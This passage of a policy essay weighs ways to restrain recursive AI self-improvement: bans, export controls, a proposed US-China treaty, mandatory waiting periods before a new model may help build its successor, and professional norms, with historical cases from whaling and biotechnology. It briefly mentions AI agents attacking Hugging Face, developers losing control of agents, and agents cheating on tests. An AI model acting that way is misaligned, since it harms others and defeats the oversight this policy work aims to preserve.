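Congress could give foreign companies that sell in the United States a reason to comply by making access to the American market depend on following the rule everywhere. The EU's AI Act already applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But a Chinese developer with few American customers could leave the American market, and American inspectors would have no right to enter its offices either way.

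A ban is even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because no government can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. Congress could forbid American websites to host a model and American cloud providers to run it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep improving it on their own machines. Harsh penalties would also fall on the wrong people. Hawley's 2025 bill borrowed its penalties from the export control law, and CoinGeek concluded that merely downloading the Chinese model DeepSeek could in theory lead to a long prison sentence. A rule aimed at large training runs would not affect these users but would still apply to anyone in the country who used an open-weight model to help build a new frontier model.

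Export controls are the main tool against a developer that no American court can reach. They can cover chips made abroad with American technology, and the machines that make chips. IFP also wants the government to track where American chips go after sale, and to help companies stop foreign rivals from training models on the output of American models. The bipartisan AI OVERWATCH Act, on exports of advanced technology to "high-risk actors", has been with the Senate banking committee since April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

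These controls limit how many experiments a developer can run and how large a model it can train. They don't stop small experiments, and some chips are smuggled past them. Khanna accused the chip company Nvidia in December of turning "a blind eye to chip smuggling". The controls are also better at slowing a country down than at changing how it uses the chips it has. A Chinese company short of chips has more reason to let agents look for methods that need less computing, which is one of the things a ban on RSI is meant to stop.

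### Khanna's treaty and the talks with China

Khanna's answer to foreign competition is a treaty. Besides the global pause on RSI that he called for at the December hearing, EdexLive lists four other principles:

- a global pause on AGI, which he described as AI that exceeds human capabilities
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- robust verification that China is keeping to the rules

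Khanna had made a similar proposal earlier in *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (2026), which set out "five key pillars" that included a global pause on superintelligence. That differs from a pause on RSI, which forbids a way of building AI rather than a result.

Ro Khanna argues that China would have its own reasons to sign a treaty. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he says self-improving AI is a bigger risk to China because it is a more closed society. A government that relies on controlling information might well fear software it can't control, but it might also want such software for surveillance, as Khanna warns. He also points out that nobody has the technology yet. That should make agreement easier, because neither country would have to give up something it already has.

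In September he wrote to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. According to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, he asked for documents on their work towards superintelligence and RSI, and asked whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental body under a treaty. He admitted they were unlikely to answer in full. He also asked the US Director of National Intelligence to assess how the United States would respond if an AI developer lost control of its agents. As a first step, he wants American and Chinese experts to recommend safeguards and ways to check them.

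The US and China have agreed to much less. At their summit in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks. Axios reported that the US also announced a channel for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November. But on the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly as it was and that China took the same position. If he is right about China, both governments disagree with Khanna.

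Some members of Congress support going further. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats published the press release *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) a week before the summit. IFP would use the dialogue to write the joint guidelines it recommends. In December, Khanna suggested that the two countries begin by stopping AI companies from automating cyberattacks and by restricting access to advanced biology models. These steps wouldn't limit RSI, but they would show whether either government keeps its promises on AI.

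### Whether a ban without China is useless

American companies still build the most capable models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only models that outsiders could test. American companies also have unreleased models, and Chinese companies presumably do too.

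If the United States stopped all frontier development and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, they would catch up in about seven months. If American progress slowed to three-quarters of the Chinese pace, they would need 28 months. Catching up would probably take longer in both cases, because developers who are behind learn from the ones ahead, and they would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped or slowed. The objection is still a serious one against a long pause by one country, because that country would eventually lose its lead and the pause might not prevent the danger.

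The argument that a ban would help Chinese competitors has less force against a ban on full RSI alone. American companies say they aren't doing that yet, so they would lose nothing at first. They would start to lose ground only if full automation became possible, a Chinese developer adopted it, and it proved much faster than research that people still review, which nobody knows. The developer would also need enough chips to run a great many agents and experiments, so export controls would do more to protect the American lead in this case than in most others.

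A ban in one country would also have some effect whatever China did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and an American law could make such companies keep people in charge of their research. If those companies would otherwise have reached full RSI first, the law could delay its arrival anywhere by several months, perhaps about as long as China's lag behind the United States. The value of the delay would depend on what safety researchers and governments did in the meantime. The law would also give American negotiators a working system of approvals and inspections to show China, which would have little reason to accept limits that the United States hadn't accepted itself.

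Congress could reduce the risk of falling behind by letting the ban lapse if there were good evidence that a foreign developer had begun full RSI. But intelligence agencies would then have to detect full RSI in China, when inspectors would struggle to prove it even inside an American company. American developers would also have a strong incentive to claim that a foreign developer had already begun.

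## Mandatory waiting periods in place of a ban

A legislature could also keep self-improvement legal but limit its speed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei mentioned a possible "speed limit" on RSI in September 2026 as a subject for global talks. On November 30 he proposed putting one into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and "pacing the frontier", which would tie further gains in capability to gains in safety.

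Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes Amodei's fourth principle. Amodei complains that people treat RSI as all or nothing, although companies have for years used AI for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants a line somewhere between those jobs and full RSI, and he suggests a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

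Anthropic adopted a shorter version. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, the company won't use a model that "advances the frontier" for research aimed at making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. A small, cheap model that doesn't advance the frontier presumably falls outside the rule. Staff can use a covered model for alignment, safety and security work from the first day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei also says the 14-day period may get longer.

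### Why a date is easier to check

To enforce a ban on full RSI, an inspector has to find out how much of the research people did and whether they understood what they approved. Under a waiting period, she has to find out when a model was first used for a given purpose. If training ended on March 1 and the wait is 60 days, the company may use the model for capability research from April 30. If a scheduler record shows that the model rewrote the next model's training code on April 12, the company has broken the rule, even if an engineer read every line.

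The rule therefore limits how often one model can help build the next, but not how much of that work is automated. On April 30, the waiting period wouldn't stop the company from telling the model to build its successor alone, though Amodei's other principles might. A 60-day wait allows at most about six successive models a year in a chain where each helps build the next, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26, more than any company could use at present.

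A company's own records are poor proof of a date unless somebody outside holds a copy. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published about three weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes that the developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some point in training, and a hash is a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights, so the auditor could later identify the model without ever having seen it. The company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the filing, which would start at 10 and might rise to 90.

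This rule is stricter than Amodei's, which restricts only capability research, but easier to enforce. Any ordinary use of the model during the wait is a breach, so the inspector doesn't have to work out what a job was for. The company goes a few weeks without the model's help on legal and sales work, which seems a small loss.

Anthropic's 14-day wait has no such check, at least in public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's hostile commentary, objects that the essay doesn't say anyone verifies the wait, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. The embedded METR team may be able to look, but nobody has announced that it will. A statute could require the log. It could also require a technical lock that keeps the new weights off the research clusters until the auditor releases them. A lock would be more dependable than an instruction to staff.

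### What remains hard to define

Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose the law covers a model that scores at least 5 points higher on an official index, and a company releases a 2-point update every month. If the regulator compares each update with the one before, none of them has to wait. annawang would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait, so the third update, 6 points above that model, would be covered. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Both versions depend on capability scores, which have the margins of error that troubled METR, and neither covers a better harness around an old model.

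It is also unclear when training ends, because developers put a model through several more stages after pre-training and may go on adjusting it for months. If the waiting period started with an early checkpoint, a company could file a rough version, train it for 60 more days and use the much better result at once. annawang avoids this by giving every checkpoint its own waiting period. But a company that fixes a safety fault on day 50 then has a new checkpoint, and must either wait another 60 days to use it or use the faulty one ten days later. Her proposal lets an auditor release a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, but an ordinary repair probably wouldn't qualify.

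annawang would let a company continue training the checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Blocking that would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and methods would pile up that the company could apply all at once later. Her exception makes sense, but it leaves a gap. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, so it is already helping to improve itself while it trains. A company might keep one model in training for a year and describe everything it did as a single long run.

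The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part to police. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes a better product. If the new model writes tests that catch agents cheating, the company can use those tests to measure the next model and then to train it. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, although Amodei says an evaluator could judge this. A law could allow only safety *testing* of the new model, as annawang's rule does. That would be much clearer, but safety researchers would have to work without the best model for up to three months, even though it was the one they most needed to understand.

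Still, these disputes are narrower than those a ban would cause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports while ignoring its spirit. A company could also game a waiting period by mislabelling jobs, but it would have to do so in dated records.

### How much time a wait would buy

During a 60-day wait, a company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use. In a hypothetical example, a company has model A and wants to build B, C and D in turn. Each takes 120 days of research at the pace possible with A. Compared with A, B makes research 1.5 times as fast and C makes it twice as fast. Training takes no time in this example, to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column shows what would happen if all research stopped during each wait.

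| Event | No wait | 60-day wait | Research stops during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finishes B | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Company may do research with B | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Company finishes C | Day 200 | Day 220 | Day 260 |
| Company may do research with C | Day 200 | Day 280 | Day 320 |
| Company finishes D | Day 260 | Day 295 | Day 380 |

While model B waits, model A does half the work on model C. B then does the other half in 40 days, instead of the 60 days that A would have needed. Model D arrives 35 days later than it would have with no waiting period, although there were two waits of 60 days each. If each wait were 14 days, D would be about 8 days late.

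The delay depends heavily on how much better each model is than the last. If B tripled the pace of research and C tripled it again, the company would finish D on day 173 without a wait and on day 240 with one. With the wait, it would finish D 67 days later, before it was allowed to use C. A waiting period therefore slows research little while progress is gradual and much more when models improve in leaps, which is roughly what a control on self-improvement should do.

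Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal on a far more detailed model of AI progress, the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They too attribute the modest effect to the fact that researchers can still use a model only slightly behind the new one. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies repeatedly and each slower round holds back the next.

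Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60–90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

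The two sets of figures fit together well, but that isn't independent confirmation, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

Lifland's figures also rest on two assumptions he calls generous, so the real delay could be shorter. He assumes the wait begins in January 2027, but Congress can't realistically pass a law that fast, and a later start leaves fewer rounds of research to slow down. He also assumes the wait applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland stresses that his numbers are medians of wide distributions.

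The underlying model, which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence, is contestable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version than the one Gould and Bostock used, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the model's February version, against 8 in METR's own. METR's model, the source of the 2032 forecast that IFP cites, doesn't assume that AI fully automates coding or acquires superhuman research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth doing.

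*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two kinds of research taste. The first is skill at choosing small experiments whose results hold up at scale, which a company can measure. The second is skill at judging whether the measured result is valuable, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the predicted date is February 2029, 20 months later. Both scenarios assume that computing power grows on a fixed path regardless of AI progress.

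So one disputed assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, nearly five times the delay from a 60-day wait. The 126-day estimate still has some value, since an error in the forecast affects both the date with a wait and the date without one. But the invented example suggests the delay would change too. If AI research speeds up more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, there would be less need for a wait, and it should also cause less delay, because a model from two months ago would be nearly as good as the newest.

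### Too short to matter

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't add that much time; 126 days is about a third of a year. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said the industry could still get dangerously close to full RSI, according to Common Dreams.

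Amodei's agency could make the wait longer. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, waiting about 174 days would produce a year of delay. The wait would probably need to be longer than that, because each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. According to annawang, the AI Futures Project earlier suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

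Lifland welcomes the waiting period and thinks even 14 days is useful practice. But he believes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that getting the risk very low would therefore take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate that deal. Failing that, he prefers caps on the computing that companies devote to AI research. Whether 126 days is worth having depends on what Anthropic and others would do with it. Four months could be enough to fix a known fault in a monitoring system, but it is very little time for a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

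Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, fear that regulating models case by case would make dangerous development seem officially approved, because nobody can reliably judge what a model might do. This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan for blocking models that lack matching safeguards, but less so to a fixed wait, which doesn't require finding that the model is safe. The agency would face the same problem if it had to decide whether to extend the wait.

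Another proposal, in Patel's (2026) *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, expects companies to keep their best models to themselves as self-improvement speeds up, because releases take work and attract political attention. The rule would give outsiders a chance to find faults that the company had missed. Release dates are also public, so anyone could check part of a company's compliance without entering its offices.

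Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't control a model well enough for the public shouldn't trust it to build the next one. He is mostly right, but public release and internal use carry different risks. Some of the millions of public users will try to trick the model into helping with a weapon, while a company's own researchers mostly won't. A model could therefore be fit for supervised research but unfit for release, and his rule would put pressure on the company to release it anyway. Patel would allow the public version to refuse frontier AI research, which would at least keep foreign developers from using it to catch up.

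### A brake in the government's hands

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects from the other direction. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the big companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors.

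A fixed wait gives officials less discretion than a licence does, because a company that has waited 60 days doesn't need anyone's permission. But an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could impose a pause by regulation, even to punish a company it disliked. Congress could address most of this concern by capping the wait, applying the same period to every company, and requiring the agency to publish reasons that a court can review. A low cap would reassure Le Pogam but make the rule useless for Lifland's purposes.

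The effect on smaller companies depends on the baseline for comparing models, which is unspecified. If the wait covers only models better than any other in the industry, it slows the leaders and helps companies that are catching up. If it covers any model from a frontier developer that is much better than that developer's last one, everyone near the frontier has to wait, and Tech Trenches is right that a rich company can more easily afford the accompanying tests and evaluators.

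Some doubt that Anthropic wants the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what the essay describes. According to Tech Trenches' summary of that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. He suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. When the essay was published, the speed limit had no bill text or sponsor.

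The remaining objection is that China wouldn't wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. It concludes that limits on computing or automated research would take away a chunk of the US lead, but probably not all of it. The 126-day estimate supports this conclusion, since a delay of about four months would leave the United States two or three months ahead even if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. The much longer wait that would satisfy Lifland could erase the whole lead unless China agreed to wait as well.

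## How norms restrain research, and what earlier cases show

A ban, licence or waiting period works only if officials can find out what a company has done. The company's researchers know much more than officials, and they can discourage a practice by refusing to take part in it or by thinking less of people who do. A norm is a rule that a group upholds in this way, without a court.

### Why people follow a rule that nobody enforces

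Suppose AI researchers had a rule that no agent may change a frontier model's training code until a person has read the change. *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) counts such a rule as a social norm if enough researchers know the rule and when it applies, and would prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that their colleagues might punish a breach. A researcher who found out that nobody else was reading the changes would probably stop reading them too.

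A norm can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Conitzer's paper. The table shows how one researcher would rank the outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), if she cared only about her own material gain and if she followed a norm of cooperation.

| Outcome | Self-interested | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 | 1 |
| She cheats, the other complies | 1 | 3 |
| Both cheat | 3 | 2 |
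| She complies, the other cheats | 4 | 4 |

The norm follower wants to do whatever the other researcher does. As in his stag hunt, the two stable outcomes are then that both comply or that both cheat.

This makes norms fragile. Suppose ten companies would each hold back as long as at least eight of the other nine did. If one company cheats, the remaining nine each still see eight others complying, and the norm survives. If two cheat, the remaining eight each see only seven others complying, and they all stop holding back. Sunstein (1996) similarly argues in *Social Norms and Social Roles* that social arrangements can be more fragile than they look because people may not be very attached to the norms behind them.

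Norms depend on what people believe about each other's conduct, and those beliefs may be wrong. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, but may collapse quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. Most frontier AI research is private in this sense, so a norm of human review could appear intact long after most companies had abandoned it.

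Some people internalize a rule, which Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, describes as attaching a psychological penalty to the forbidden act. He argues that a rational person will do this when the commitment brings some advantage. For example, an engineer known for never skipping a review might get more responsibility. She would also review changes when she was alone in the office, which no inspector could ensure.

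Many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. People may keep obeying a norm that most of them privately dislike because each thinks the others support it. For example, the engineers at an AI company could all privately think that agents were taking over too fast, but keep quiet because everyone else seemed enthusiastic.

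### What whalers managed without courts

In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson looks at how whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries settled who owned a whale that two ships had hunted. The whalers governed themselves well for a long time, even though a single whale could be worth more than $2,000, or about three times an American family's yearly income.

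British whalers off Greenland held that a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which often broke the line, and tended to give the whale to whoever first harpooned it and kept up the chase. No government or trade association seems to have issued these rules. Even so, American whalers went more than a century without taking ownership disputes to American courts, as far as the published cases show.

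Ellickson's explanation is that whalers were a close-knit group, meaning they had continuing relationships and enough information and power to keep one another in line. They came from a few small ports, and their captains visited each other at sea. A captain who stole a whale could expect people at home to hear about it.

The arrangement seems to have weakened when the industry declined. The five reported American cases about whales at sea all came from the Sea of Okhotsk, near Japan, and at least four involved whales caught between 1852 and 1862. Ellickson suggests that some captains saw their last voyages coming and had less reason to protect their reputations. He also offers another explanation, that the local whales suited a different rule, so the cases are thin evidence that decline weakened the arrangement. But a company that expected the first developer of full RSI to win the whole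 industry would, like a captain on his last voyage, have less reason to protect its reputation.

A more serious problem with relying on a close-knit group is that its norms may not prevent wider harm. The whalers' norms helped them avoid fights and kill whales efficiently, and the whalers soon emptied one hunting ground after another. Ellickson thinks a formal organization would probably have been better at setting quotas, which require scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring. He also warns that norms that enrich a group may impoverish outsiders by more than the group gains. If full RSI went badly, most of the people it harmed would be outsiders.

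*The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of Ellickson's later book on ranchers, criticizes him for not explaining where good norms come from. Some come from people who set out to create them, whom Sunstein calls "norm entrepreneurs". *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments on simple conventions in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn an established one. The volunteers gave up very little by switching, though, so a company that would have to give up a lead over its rivals would presumably be harder to persuade.

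### The levers in research

Researchers and the institutions around them have several ways to make a breach costly:

- *Hiring.* A laboratory can turn away someone who has broken the rules, and graduates can avoid an employer with a bad name.
- *Refusal.* A specialist can decline a task. This matters most when few others could do it.
- *Peer review.* A journal or conference can reject work that the authors shouldn't have done, so they get no credit for it.
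- *Funding.* A foundation or government agency can refuse a grant, or take one back.
- *Professional codes.* A society can write down what it expects and expel members who ignore it.
- *Public shame.* Colleagues, journalists and relatives can make it unpleasant to be known for a certain kind of work.

Peer review and grant conditions restrain a large AI company much less than they restrain a university, because the company pays for its own research and doesn't have to publish it. Norms can still affect the company through its staff, by making researchers harder to hire or by leading them to refuse the work or feel ashamed of it.

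These penalties fit easily into Becker's model of deterrence. An engineer who weighs all the costs will obey a rule when

p × F + q × S + C > G

As before, *p* × *F* is the expected official penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach. The chance that colleagues find out is *q*, and *S* is the harm their disapproval would do her. *C* is the guilt she would feel even if nobody found out.

Suppose a researcher would earn a $200,000 bonus by skipping a review, and there is a 5% chance that the regulator would fine her $500,000. The expected fine is only $25,000. But if there is also a 50% chance that her colleagues would notice, and a bad reputation would cost her $400,000 in future pay, the expected penalty rises by $200,000. The total of $225,000 is just enough to deter her, even if she feels no guilt. If skipping the review would instead add $5 million to the value of her shares, the same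 penalties would be far too small. Norms therefore weaken as the profit from a breach grows, unless conscience or reputation matters more to people when the stakes are higher. That is surely true of some people, but it would be rash to depend on it.

### Why norms might suit self-improvement

The best reason to try norms on RSI is that the conduct is hard to define and detect, which hampers prosecutors more than colleagues. A prosecutor would have to prove that nobody had properly reviewed a training run, while an engineer on the team may already know that the person approving the changes never opens the files. She can also judge intent if she was at the meeting where the manager said the review was only for show. She can refuse to work with that manager again without proof beyond reasonable doubt, and she can disapprove of workarounds that comply with the wording of the rule.

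Still, the whalers' example is a reason not to assume that norms cope well with vagueness. Whalers preferred rules with clear beginnings and endings. They never adopted a rule that gave a whale to the ship with a "reasonable prospect" of catching it, which Ellickson thinks would have caused endless arguments. A norm against "too much" automation would cause similar arguments, because each team could sincerely believe that its own use of agents was fine.

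Schneider's *A case for AI taboos* argues for taboos in everyday AI use, where people who know the dangers tend to think they are too careful to be caught out. Cultures often deal with such temptations by banning more than the harmful act, as some religions ban all statues to prevent the worship of a few. An equivalent for AI developers might be a rule that agents never touch a frontier model's training code unless a person is watching. This would rule out a lot of harmless work, but developers wouldn't have to judge whether they were being careful enough. Schneider admits that taboos can be excessive or wrong, and that they need sanctions to work.

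Informal judgement can also be unfair. A famous scientist may get away with something that would end a student's career, and a popular engineer may get the benefit of the doubt when an awkward one doesn't. Colleagues can ruin someone over a rumour because, unlike a court, they don't have to hear both sides or give reasons.

Norms also bind only people who care what the group thinks. An engineer in San Francisco may fear the disapproval of other AI researchers, while a team in another country or a military laboratory may never hear of it. Baronchelli thinks appeals to halt self-improving AI are hard to put into practice because the research happens in private. He also finds that AI changes much faster than norms usually form, and that institutions often copy whichever one acts first or has the most prestige. If the first company to adopt a practice chose it for its own benefit, the others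 may copy a bad norm.

### What a law could do even if people evaded it

A law can influence norms, so a ban might have some effect even if inspectors rarely caught anyone. tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, argues on the forum LessWrong that making research towards AGI illegal would slow it down even if researchers could physically evade the ban. Researchers generally want to have ideas they can publish and to do work their society regards as good or at least neutral. The author claims to know almost nothing about policy, but legal scholars have made similar arguments for decades.

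The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* summarizes law professor Richard McAdams's two theories of how law can change conduct without threats. One is that law helps people coordinate. Drivers obey a one-way sign largely because they expect everyone else to and don't want a collision. The other is that people learn from a law how risky an activity is, for example, or how many others disapprove of it.

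Both could apply to RSI. There are many possible lines between an agent that fixes a bug and one that builds its own successor, and researchers who wanted to hold back might not agree on one by themselves. A statute would give them a line that each could expect the others to know. An engineer with private doubts would also learn from it that a majority of legislators shared them.

A Swiss study gives some evidence that even token penalties matter. Some cantons used to fine people about a franc for not voting. Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell significantly in cantons that abolished the fine, although hardly anyone could have been voting to save a franc. But most Swiss people already thought a good citizen should vote.

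The effect can reverse when people think a law is wrong. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters published the code as a book, and other programmers printed a short encryption program on T-shirts. By the time federal investigators dropped their case against Zimmermann in 1996, he was a hero to many in his field. An AI researcher who believes that faster progress will cure cancer might likewise think a ban on RSI is wrong.

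Nadler (2017) helps explain the difference. She argues that people's responses to law depend on social influence and on the groups they are committed to. If she is right, a law passed by Congress would have more effect on AI researchers if people they respect supported it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer is more sceptical, arguing in *The Force of Law* (2015) that coercion explains more of people's obedience than many legal theorists admit.

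The law review article *Expressive Enforcement* argues that much of what a law expresses depends on how officials enforce it. If Congress banned RSI and the government then ignored obvious breaches for two years, researchers could reasonably conclude that nobody had meant it. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, argues that legislators shouldn't pass a law with bad consequences just because it makes a noble statement. That objection would apply to a ban that drove careful researchers out of the field and left the work to careless ones.

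### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have tried to restrain their own research several times, and the results depended a good deal on who could see a breach and how much someone could gain from committing one.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* and other journals. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

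By Berg's account, everyone complied, although no law required it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed to let most of the research resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

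Circumstances favoured the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their members knew one another, and anyone who wanted credit had to publish and so reveal what they had done. Breaking the pause would have given a scientist a few months' lead over others and very little money. The pause was also easier to accept because it had a planned end.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' rules into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, but companies could choose whether to follow them. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance. NIH later relaxed the guidelines as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents didn't happen.

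Norms were harder to maintain once researchers could gain from breaking them. In 1977 teams were racing to clone the commercially valuable gene for insulin. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned about the breach only when *Science* reported it that September. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and had to step down as a division head. NIH could punish him severely without going to court because he depended on its money, but no agency has similar power over a frontier AI developer.

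### Heritable genome editing

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV. They could pass any changes on to their own children.

Scientists did have a norm against creating gene-edited babies, though it was not very clear. The organizers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. A 2017 report by the US National Academies then listed conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable. He Jiankui cited that report in his defence. Almost no one else thought he had met its conditions, but having a list of conditions allowed him to argue that he had.

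Several colleagues knew of He Jiankui's plans. Jon Cohen's 2019 investigation for *Science* describes a "circle of trust" that included scientists in the United States. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had told He Jiankui in person that he strongly disapproved, and believed he had talked him out of it. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected to the pregnancy and asked not to hear any more about it. Neither gave a public warning.

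The He Jiankui case counts against the idea that norms work because colleagues can see what inspectors can't. Colleagues knew about his experiment, and some objected, but nobody stopped him. They had no obvious person to tell, and each had reasons to keep his secret. The social penalty was severe, but it came only after the gene-edited girls were born. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so of the news, and his university dismissed him. Before the announcement, he had apparently expected the kind of fame that the pioneers of in vitro fertilization eventually won, and the threat of shame won't deter someone who expects admiration.

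In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. No Chinese law specifically made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, so the court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence. China then added that crime to its criminal code, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Many other countries already had bans. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions.

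As far as anyone knows, no one has repeated the experiment since the third child from his project was born in 2019. Law and disgrace may be part of the reason, but the technique also remains unsafe and few parents need it. The norm may become harder to maintain as investors take an interest. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

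### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The treaty therefore relies heavily on governments' reluctance to be known for making such weapons.

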